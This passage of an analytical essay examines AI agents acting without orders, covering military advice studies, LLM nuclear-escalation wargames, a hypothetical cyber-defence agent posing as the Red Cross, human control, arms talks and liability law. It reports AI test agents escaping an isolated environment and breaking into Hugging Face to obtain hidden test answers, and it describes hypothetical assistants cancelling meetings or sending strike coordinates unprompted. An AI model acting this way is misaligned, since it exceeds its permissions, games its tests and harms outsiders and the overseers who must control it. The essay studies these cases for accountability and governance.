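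The cadets' written reasons also shifted with the advice. In the robot group, 49% mentioned keeping total deaths low after being advised to do so, compared with 22% after the opposite advice, while mentions of protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Statements of plain obedience never exceeded 8% of the explanations, and one cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." An officer's sincere belief that she reached a decision by herself is therefore weak evidence that her assistant didn't influence it. However, the advice may have helped the cadets by leading them to weigh a good reason they had overlooked, and the experiment can't distinguish this from deference.

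Every cadet received the advice in the same order, so they may have swung back because protecting civilians appealed to them, as most already leaned that way, or because this advice came last. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers just because they were asked again. The study also didn't compare them with cadets who had just met their adviser. Three months with an adviser may have mattered less than it sounds, since one cadet with a human adviser could not remember who that was.

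Most importantly for agents that take the initiative, the robot gave its advice when the researchers had scheduled it rather than volunteering it. Unprompted advice might carry more weight because it seems urgent, or less because it interrupts. The researchers measured the advice's influence but did not test either possibility.

### What language models advise in simulated crises

Early evidence on the quality of such advice came in 2024 from Rivera and colleagues, who tested five off-the-shelf models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models made military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

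In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

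In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude reached the tactical level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These rates are lower than the overall rate because a game counts if either side escalates. The figures may overstate how often players fired nuclear weapons, because Payne also counts every choice above the tactical level, including a strategic threat that Claude, in its reasoning, placed "below actual nuclear use".

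All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to all-out war. In 329 turns, the models never used any of the eight actions that ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. A losing model would at most reduce the violence.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost to both rivals. In games with one, it reached that level every time and won 75%. A buyer who had tested it only on open-ended crises would have thought it too timid. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

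The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that escalated was therefore often playing well. About six months earlier, Payne had found much less escalation in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), where models faced more than 700 geopolitical decisions framed as gains or losses and chose to escalate only once.

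*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that much can depend on a detail that does not look like a safety setting. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed nation on a single move against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch always won, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Even when their side was already certain to win, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended a launch in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

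Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent kept the wording of the scenario the same and added an instruction to the English prompt about which language to use for all analysis. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to analyse in English and 37% when told to analyse in Japanese. Most of the nine models showed no such effect because they launched almost regardless of language.

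Touchent framed the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The framing makes the results less like real advice, but it also exposes a weakness in the refusals. An officer who told her assistant that the plan was for an exercise might get an answer the model would otherwise have withheld.

The largest of these tests resembles staff work a little more, because planners often give a commander several courses of action to compare. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share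 of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A major who consults her assistant once would see one recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that the next run might contradict it. Consistency alone is not enough, since Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models, also recommended nuclear use most often.

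The share of nuclear answers also varied with the country the model advised, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias because countries' nuclear doctrines differ and the researchers had no answers from human experts to compare with.

These rates range from almost never to always, so none predicts how often an assistant would recommend a nuclear threat, or an ordinary artillery strike, to a real headquarters. Each rate depends on the model, the rules, the assigned role and how the question is asked. In a game, nobody dies, the options are fixed, and no lawyer or intelligence officer argues back. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions.

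A game is more useful for finding what changes a model's advice. In the tests, advice changed with a deadline, the language setting, the name of a country and chance, all of which can vary from day to day in an operations room. Escalation is only one kind of bad advice, so *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds measures of legal and moral risk to simulated conflicts. No game in this group had a human commander receiving the model's advice, and the cadets' advisers delivered recommendations that researchers had written. No one has measured how often a model's unstable advice would change an officer's order.

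### Action that nobody ordered

The best-known story about a military machine acting against orders is hypothetical. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, seemed to tell a London conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator for interfering with its mission. Worldcrunch reports that he soon clarified he had described a thought experiment and no such simulation had been run, though he called the outcome plausible. The story can illustrate a worry about badly chosen goals but provides no evidence about drones.

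A less dramatic argument deserves more attention because it starts with a task that hardly anyone objects to. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, consider software that defends military networks by itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), they argue that such software could learn to pose as the Red Cross without any human suggesting it.

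They argue that armed forces face pressure to let software choose how to respond to attacks, because human defenders are too few and attacks can come faster than people can respond. One way to build such software is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and repeats those that score well against a goal, such as the fewest successful attacks. An agent trained this way may have data showing that attackers hit Red Cross systems less often, or it may have read that the organisation's status gives protection. It can also create decoys, a common defence in which a computer imitates another system to mislead intruders. If a decoy that looks like a Red Cross server lowers the number of attacks, building one improves the agent's score.

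Kwik and Wiese argue that this could happen but offer no case in which it has. Each step in their argument is plausible, however, and none requires a malfunction or malice. The harm would fall mainly on outsiders, because attackers who learn that a Red Cross emblem may hide a military server have less reason to spare sites that use the emblem legitimately.

Good faith also protects an operator less than one might expect. Lawyers distinguish the misuse of protective emblems from perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and betraying trust in legal protection. Perfidy requires an intention to deceive, so the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* covers only cases where human designers or operators act in bad faith. The ban on misusing protective emblems, however, is absolute. On Kwik and Wiese's reading, misuse breaks the law even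 if nobody intended or foresaw it, and even if it deceived only another machine.

Other disguises are harder to judge. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems lawful if it is purely defensive, but lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy. It is also unclear whether an internet address or a piece of hidden data counts as an emblem, since the rules were written for painted signs and flags.

In the terms used for the consultant's assistant, the false emblem is closer to malfeasance than misfeasance, because the operator had allowed decoys in general but nobody could lawfully have allowed this one. Kwik and Wiese suggest training the agent with human-made limits on which names, signs and addresses it may imitate, though they warn that this is technically difficult when the agent has very many possible actions. They also want protected organisations to use digital emblems that carry a certificate,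 which an agent would be very unlikely to fake. The Red Cross has begun testing such an emblem.

### The gaps in an ordinary order

Kwik and Wiese's agent pursues a numerical goal, but the major's assistant takes orders in English, so it could also do something she didn't order by misinterpreting her words. If she types, "Get the bridge road clear before the convoy moves at six," "clear" could mean towing away wrecks, searching for mines, stopping civilian traffic or driving off enemy troops. Two convoys may be due, and six could be morning or evening. A captain who attended the afternoon briefing would know that she wants the road searched for mines before the fuel convoy moves at six in the morning, and that the brigade has no authority to stop civilian cars.

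In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone explains that ordinary sentences are short because speakers leave out what the listener can get from the surroundings, earlier conversation or shared knowledge. Words also have several meanings, and the context usually settles which one applies. In a programming language, by contrast, each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer will need.

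An agent's language model reads the major's sentence and generates exact instructions for a tool, such as a message telling the military police to close the road at 05:00. That message has to contain a place, a time and an action, whether or not she supplied them. If the briefing isn't in the text the model receives, the model fills in the missing details with whatever its training makes most likely. The message looks as precise as one she had specified in full, so she can't tell from it which parts are guesses.

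Armed forces already restrict ordinary language because it is risky. They use standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, code words and readback, in which the receiver repeats the order. Readback would help the major if the assistant listed its guesses, but not if it repeated "clear the road" without saying how it interpreted the phrase. Freestone argues that agents would remain unsuited to high-stakes work even if they understood orders as reliably as people do. He advises against using them for tasks that need much trust or independent decision-making, but considers summaries, searches and translations relatively safe.

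Commanders could object that they often leave gaps in orders deliberately. Many armies teach officers to state the purpose of an operation and let subordinates choose the means, because the situation will have changed by the time they act. That works when subordinates share the commander's training, know the law and expect to answer for what they do. An agent may have read all the manuals but not know what was said in that afternoon's briefing.

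Freestone's contrast with programming also has a limit. Even if the cyber-defence agent's goal were an exact number, the agent could still use the trick with the emblem, because an exact goal doesn't list the forbidden ways of reaching it. Replacing English with code would remove the doubt about "clear" and "six" but not this problem. His low-risk tasks can also cause harm. A summary that leaves out one report about refugees on the bridge road could do as much damage as a badly worded order.

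### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and military lawyers often address these worries by demanding meaningful human control, which means that a system responds to human reasons and an informed person can answer for what it does. If the major learns that the convoy isn't coming, the agent's plans for the road should change. Someone should also have understood what the agent was likely to do and be able to justify letting it. This differs from a commander's legal responsibility for the crimes of subordinates.

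A person who only presses a button may not meet that standard. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful when someone supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in time, or approves a target chosen by a system whose reasoning they can't understand. These examples illustrate two pressures on the major, speed and deference.

An assistant can propose strikes faster than a person can check them. If it proposes 40 an hour and each takes ten minutes to check against recent images, the major can check six and must either approve the other 34 on trust or let them wait. She has the final say over all 40 but is informed about only six. Her superiors could restore her control by slowing the system or adding staff, but they would lose some of the speed they bought it for. Project Ploughshares points to Thunderforge, a US programme for AI-assisted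 planning that aims at decisions at "machine speed".

In network defence, even one human approval may take too long. People can then control the agent only by deciding beforehand which systems it may cut off and which identities it may never imitate. These limits reflect only the reasons somebody thought of at the time. They would not have stopped a fake Red Cross server if nobody had considered the possibility, so people also need a way to add limits later and to halt the agent when it does something strange.

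Deference is harder to detect, because more time doesn't necessarily prevent it. The cadets were not under fire, and about half still moved towards the robot's recommendation. The human adviser moved just as large a share, so a machine's influence on someone doesn't by itself mean that control has failed. But a human staff officer can answer for bad advice and has a record that the commander knows. The same model may also advise every brigade in an army, so one flaw in its judgement would affect them all at once.

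Better information helps somewhat. According to Worldcrunch, Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, suggests that systems able to explain their decisions should display figures such as the expected number of civilian casualties. This would give the major something to check. A language model's account of why it recommended a strike is less useful, because it deserves no more trust than the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values side by side, though they did not test that format. It would at least keep the latest argument from being the only one in view.

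### When a military agent should speak up

An assistant that only answered questions would avoid some of these harms and cause others. Suppose the brigade's target list is two days old and includes a building the enemy had used as a store. This morning, a report among 300 others mentions that children are back at school there. The major has no reason to ask about it. The assistant could compare the report with the list and warn her before the guns fire, which a tired staff officer might not manage in time. Staying silent would be nonfeasance if her standing instructions told it to make such comparisons.

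The assistant could also object to a plan. If a draft order has ambulances marked with the red cross carrying ammunition to the front, the plan misuses a protected emblem, as the fake server does. An agent trained to assist with whatever it receives would improve the ambulances' route without raising the problem. A good legal adviser would point out the misuse without being asked, and soldiers are expected to refuse plainly criminal orders.

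The cadet study offers some support for letting agents raise such objections. After the advice to protect civilians, 34 of the 62 cadets changed their answers, all towards fewer civilian deaths. The influence that makes bad advice dangerous can therefore also make a warning effective, although this result has the same limits, including the fixed order and the lack of a group that received no advice.

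Mistaken objections can also do harm. If the major holds fire because the assistant objects over a school that closed again last week, the enemy guns behind it may kill her soldiers. An enemy who knows that the assistant reacts to reports of children could plant such reports, much as a researcher made the agent Ash spread a false emergency. She also can't treat the assistant's silence as approval, because a model that contradicts itself about nuclear threats may object to an unlawful plan in one run and miss it in the next.

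These problems are reasons not to let the agent block the strike, but they are much weaker reasons to stop it from speaking. It can name the report, give its time and source, and say that it conflicts with the list. The major may be able to settle the conflict with one drone flight. The plan with the ambulances is harder to deal with if she wrote it herself, because an agent that reports only to her can object only to the person responsible, like one that reports only to a finance director who is stealing. But armed forces employ legal advisers, and a commander could arrange in advance for such objections to reach one.

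### What states have agreed by December 2026

Governments are far more willing to endorse human control than to define it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan) have promised, in varying terms, that people will make any decision to use them. Israel and North Korea have not. Jensen and colleagues point out that a language model can still shape the assessments and options that reach the person who decides.

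The United States and China went further in November 2026, at least in words. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A longer quotation in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) mentions only major actions. In it, Bessent said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

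According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Its reach depends on what counts as a "major" military action, and a false Red Cross server or a message closing a road probably would not. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, since the officer would meet it by approving 34 strikes that she had no time to check.

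In the same week, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, as Ziegler (2026) recounts in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest.

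The UN conference on autonomous weapons settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, attributes the final collapse to Russian objections after an all-night session.

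Even the treaty that most of those states wanted would have concerned weapons that select and attack targets. The major's assistant only recommends, summarises and passes on instructions, so a brigade could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons while its officers accepted every recommendation the assistant made.

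## Settling who answers for what the agent does

When an agent does something nobody asked for, no one has approved the act, and everyone connected with the agent may sincerely believe that someone else should answer for it. By contrast, an officer who accepts her assistant's recommendation at least puts her name to the order that follows.

Suppose the consultant's firm bought her assistant from a developer and set it up for its staff. The assistant cancels Thursday's review, the client leaves, and the firm loses £60,000 a year in fees. The consultant points out that she never asked for a cancellation. The firm replies that she connected the assistant to her diary and told it to keep her week manageable. The developer had warned of mistakes in its terms of service, and the firm chose to leave cancellations switched on. These points are all true, and there would be little to argue about if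 she had typed "cancel Thursday's review".

A week before release, the developer could have made the assistant ask before cancelling, the firm could have switched cancellations off, and the consultant could have listed her most important clients. Any of these steps could have prevented the loss, but each party left it to the others because nobody had said whose job it was. When people settle responsibility early, they know which precautions are theirs while they can still take them.

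Answering for an act can mean explaining it, repairing the damage, paying for it or accepting blame, and these duties can fall on different people. An employer often pays for damage when only an employee deserves blame, and sometimes someone has to pay even though nobody deserves blame.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. An agent running on the models escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's hidden answers. Hugging Face said that the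 intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

Headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the word was wrong because the agent had done what OpenAI asked, even though it cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Nobody had told the agent to attack another company, and doing so was not an acceptable way to finish the task.

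*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that these labels hide decisions by managers. Nguyen and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own disclosures that about nine weeks passed between the first warning signs in late May and the end of the experiments in late July. After an alert in June, staff advised that the tests could continue. After a more serious alert in early July, OpenAI took partial precautions and resumed the tests three days before the break-in began. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who start from the model's behaviour will end up building a defence for the company.

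Both points can be right, because Hobbhahn's concerns what OpenAI wanted and the other concerns what its managers knew and did. Similarly, a farmer who puts a bull back in the same field after it has twice broken through the fence may have to answer for it injuring a walker, even though he never told it to.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far, though, when they call a model's outputs "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". Even if that is true of every output, investigators still have to find out which decision led to a particular one. They also need to study how the models behaved, because how careless it was to resume the tests depends on what staff had already seen the models do. Much of the public record comes from OpenAI, and an outside report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

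Investigators with legal powers are now seeking more information. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California has opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Delaware has also served one (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and by Alabama,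 Montana and Florida.

The break-in was closer to malfeasance than misfeasance, because OpenAI had no right to permit an attack on another company's systems. It is also simpler than the consultant's case in one respect, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and chose the test, whereas three parties share those roles for her assistant.

### Who could answer

When many people contribute to a result, each can truthfully say that their own part was small. Lawyers and philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

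The developer knows most about how the assistant behaves, has the test results and can fix a fault for every customer at once. But it never sees the consultant's diary and can't know that this client was already thinking of leaving.

The firm does know its clients. It also chose the assistant, wrote the standing instructions and hoped to profit from the time saved, although it can't inspect or retrain the model. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give another reason to look at whoever deploys an agent. In February 2025, OpenAI published a specification requiring its models to put the deploying platform's instructions first, then those of the developer building on it, then the user's. The consultant may think of herself as the principal, but her instructions would rank third. Desai and Riedl argue that an agent following this ranking is legally closer to being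 the deploying organisation's agent than the user's.

The consultant could still be held responsible, because she gave the assistant access and knows her own priorities best. But she didn't choose the act and may not have known about it until the client rang. Users also differ in how much choice they had about using AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who decides to use a self-driving car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in her care. The consultant is more like the patient if her firm installed the assistant without asking her.

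In the brigade, a commander has more control over the assistant than most users do. She can order people to switch it off, and armed forces already expect her to answer for what happens under her command. But she probably didn't choose the model, and she may have first encountered it on deployment.

The remaining candidate is the agent itself. It took the last step before the harm, but it has no money, it can't reliably explain its own behaviour, and shutting it down compensates nobody. Companies can still find it attractive to blame the agent. When Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to honour, the company argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. Desai and Riedl consider the argument predictable and dangerous, because the more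 independence the law grants to software, the more companies will use it to limit their own liability.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) proposes choosing among the human candidates by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. Relevant evidence includes who had access to safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who has the money and skill to repair the harm. In the case of the consultant's assistant, this makes the developer and the firm much stronger candidates than the consultant.

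The person who could most easily have prevented a harm may not be the one who can compensate the victim. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could easily have prevented the attack by reading the article before publication, but Shambaugh couldn't get compensation from someone he couldn't identify. The companies that supplied the models have money, but none of them gave the agent its combative character. A rule that always held the party with money liable would make developers pay for their customers' carelessness and give those customers less reason to be careful.

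### Whether an agent can deserve blame

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes several senses of agency. Basic agency is the ability to pursue goals while adapting to one's surroundings, which even a bacterium has. Autonomous agency also requires values of one's own and the ability to examine and revise them. Moral agents can answer to moral requirements and deserve blame for violating them. Formosa and colleagues treat as standard the view that moral agency requires the capacity to deliberate rationally and enough grasp of right and wrong to recognise a moral requirement. A bear that takes food from a campsite acts with a purpose, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for theft.

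They argue that current AI systems have none of these kinds of agency, not even the bacterium's. A language model pursues objectives that people gave it, and training fixes its values. They compare the model to a person raised under severe oppression, but say the model can't step back and question what it has absorbed.

Part of this argument has weakened because Formosa and colleagues describe language models as purely reactive and unable to learn from events, while some agents now keep notes, work for days and adjust to feedback. These abilities make it harder to deny that such agents have some kind of basic agency. They are much weaker evidence that the agents deserve blame, because an assistant can remember that the consultant dislikes early meetings without having values that it has examined and accepted.

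*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reaches a similar conclusion about present systems for different reasons. Semler denies that moral agency requires consciousness, so a machine could in principle be a moral agent. It would have to be capable of intentional action, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler argues that existing systems can't act intentionally because they have no mental states, and thinks this is true on two accounts of what mental states are. On the first, a system has mental states if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain its behaviour. On the second, it has them if something inside it represents the world.

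Semler also distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, which can act wrongly, from "responsible" moral agents, which can also deserve blame. Under this distinction, a future machine could act wrongly even though blaming it would be a mistake.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the developer tested the assistant carefully, the firm set sensible limits and the consultant paid attention, but the assistant still caused serious harm that none of them could have predicted. Blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the assistant makes no sense if Formosa and colleagues or Semler are right. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

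Some reply that the gap disappears once we consider the decision to release an assistant that would sometimes misjudge, even if nobody predicted this particular cancellation. If the assistant wrongly cancels one meeting for every 100,000 decisions and makes ten million decisions a month, the developer can expect about 100 wrong cancellations a month without knowing which ones. It can fairly answer for that total because it knew about it and accepted it. This reply works less well for kinds of harm that nobody had imagined, because the developer had no expected total to accept.

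Others concede that nobody may deserve blame, but think this matters less than it seems. A haulage company can owe a client compensation and an explanation when a lorry's brakes fail despite proper maintenance. This covers the client's losses, but it may not satisfy someone in Shambaugh's position, who could reasonably want to hear from a person who accepts that they wronged him.

People can also agree beforehand to answer for whatever an agent does. This gives the victim somebody who has to explain what happened, repair the damage and pay compensation, though it can't make that person guilty of something they couldn't prevent.

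Semler would avoid some gaps by keeping certain decisions away from machines. On this view, delegating a moral decision to an AI system is wrong even if its outputs are reliable, because it replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. This is persuasive for a choice such as which of two wounded soldiers to evacuate first. But if the assistant would save more soldiers than an exhausted officer, leaving the choice to the officer means fewer are saved, and the soldiers might reasonably prefer the assistant. The view also helps little with the consultant's diary, where a decision can look purely administrative until it lets down a client or a child.

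### Negligence and defective products

Courts can decide who is liable without first settling what an agent is. Suppose the consultant who keeps buying antacids delays seeing a doctor because her assistant suggested a reflux remedy without being asked. She then has a heart attack that earlier treatment might have prevented.

To win a negligence claim, she would generally have to show that the developer or the firm failed to take reasonable care, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, and that the failure caused her injury. Causation looks especially difficult to prove, since she might have blamed heartburn anyway. Herbosch replies that courts already face this difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be certain how a patient would have fared with proper treatment, and that they could extend their solutions from those cases to AI.

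She could instead claim that the assistant was a defective product. Lawyers distinguish a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design (a brake with a cracked part), from a design defect, where the design itself is unsafe (a brake too weak for its car). Under US law, a claimant can usually win a manufacturing defect case without proving carelessness, but often has to identify a safer alternative to prove a design defect. AI fits this distinction poorly, and Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under that proposal, the consultant would have an easier claim if the assistant's training data contained too few cases in which heartburn turned out to be heart disease.

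Herbosch concludes that tort law should be refined rather than replaced, and that AI is mostly less exceptional than legal scholars assume. AI poses special difficulties when a system is very complex or opaque, or when many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for them. In the latter case, making the developer pay for all the harm could discourage a product that does more good than harm.

An agent that chooses its own task makes both kinds of claim harder to prove. A court can ask whether a brake was safe because everyone knows what a brake is for. But the firm set up the assistant to manage diaries and orders, and nobody had decided whether its purpose included commenting on the consultant's health. Desai and Riedl add that older software has a finite set of responses, even if there are too many to test completely, while an agent built on a language model has no clear limit. The developer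 can't test every task the assistant might take up, so the consultant may struggle to identify which test the developer should have run.

She would do better to challenge an earlier decision. The developer could have restricted the subjects the assistant may raise unprompted, and the firm could have asked for this. A court can decide whether the developer or the firm was careless to leave health unrestricted, and it doesn't need to work out why the model made the suggestion.

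### Authority and the law of agency

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as a company's buyer or a client's lawyer. It applies when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The principal must then honour contracts that the agent makes with authority. The principal is also liable for the agent's wrongs to outsiders if the agent had actual authority for the conduct or if the principal later approves (ratifies) it.

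Authority extends beyond the words of an instruction. Desai and Riedl imagine telling a human assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although two other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the matter was urgent and someone in that position could reasonably believe the principal would agree.

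Desai and Riedl reject applying these rules directly to AI agents, because software can't consent to a relationship and doesn't fear a lawsuit or the loss of its pay. They use the rules as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Kolt also draws ideas from agency law without claiming that it already governs AI agents. So the consultant's assistant is an agent only in the everyday sense, but a legislature could still adopt a rule about authority, or a contract could include one.

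Such a rule is easier to apply when somebody has assigned an errand. Suppose the assistant finds the document in a drafts folder, concludes that it should arrive by nine and spends $150 on a courier without being asked. Whether there was an errand at all now matters much more than the courier's price, and asking what the assistant "reasonably believed" doesn't help much if it has no beliefs. That has to be clear from the consultant's standing instructions, and an instruction like "Keep my week manageable" is too vague to settle it.

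Limiting the principal's liability to authorised acts also creates a bad incentive, because the further an agent oversteps, the stronger the principal's claim that the act was unauthorised. Kolt cites a related warning from earlier legal scholarship that operators could escape liability by failing to control their agents if liability depends on how much control the principal has.

Another rule of agency law avoids much of this problem by making a principal liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests lawmakers could create a comparable rule for the organisations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. It would cover unauthorised acts, including those nobody asked for, and would direct attention to the kind of decision that Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to examine at OpenAI.

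Even this rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Nobody at the firm could have foreseen that the assistant would cancel this client's review on this Monday, but they could have foreseen that an assistant with permission to cancel meetings would sometimes cancel an important one. The broader description is fairer here because the firm could have acted on it.

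It is also hard to decide how much care to demand. Agency law expects more from agents with special skills, which suggests holding a medical assistant to a higher standard than a general one. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies that would do it less safely. A general assistant that volunteers medical advice could also be held to the lower standard, which seems backwards. One possible answer is to set the standard by what the agent does, so that if it gives medical advice unprompted, its maker should meet the standard for medical advice.

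### Naming a human owner

All these routes take time, and anyone an agent is harming needs somebody to contact now. One proposal is to name a human owner for every agent before it starts work. Kolt quotes a 2023 paper in which OpenAI researchers write that "at least one human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. An "entity" could be a company, whereas a named owner is a person whose phone number is listed in a register. Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents could end up like abandoned satellites if nobody knows who set them up or how to turn them off.

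With such a register, Shambaugh could have asked somebody to stop the agent after the attack.

An organisation could name a junior employee as an agent's owner, then blame that person for decisions that others made. An owner therefore needs to see the alerts and test results, and needs the power to stop the agent without first asking permission. The job must also be small enough for one person to do. If one person owns 500 agents, and each raises one alert a day that takes five minutes to check, the checks would take nearly 42 hours a day.

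Owners also need protection when they use their power, since stopping a profitable agent will annoy people. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. That alone doesn't show why they lost their jobs, but it could discourage others from speaking up. Naming an owner to explain the agent's actions and intervene shouldn't free the organisation from paying for harm the agent causes.

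### When a commander could not have known

Armed forces already have something like a named owner, because every unit has a commander. International criminal law also makes commanders answer for some crimes they didn't order, a principle called command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known that they were committing the crimes or were about to. She must also have failed to take reasonable steps within her power to prevent the crimes, stop them or have them investigated.

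Suppose that while the major is asleep, her assistant compares two lists and wrongly concludes that the building now used as a school is still an enemy storehouse. Without being asked, it sends the building's coordinates to a drone crew. The crew believes the message came from the major and attacks, killing children.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Most war crimes require intention or knowledge, but the crew made an honest mistake, and the assistant has neither intention nor knowledge in the sense that criminal law requires. There may therefore be no crime for which the major could answer. Treating the assistant as a subordinate would not solve this, because the major must still have known, or had reason to know, what it was about to do. If it had never sent an unrequested message before, and nobody had told her that it could, she had no such reason.

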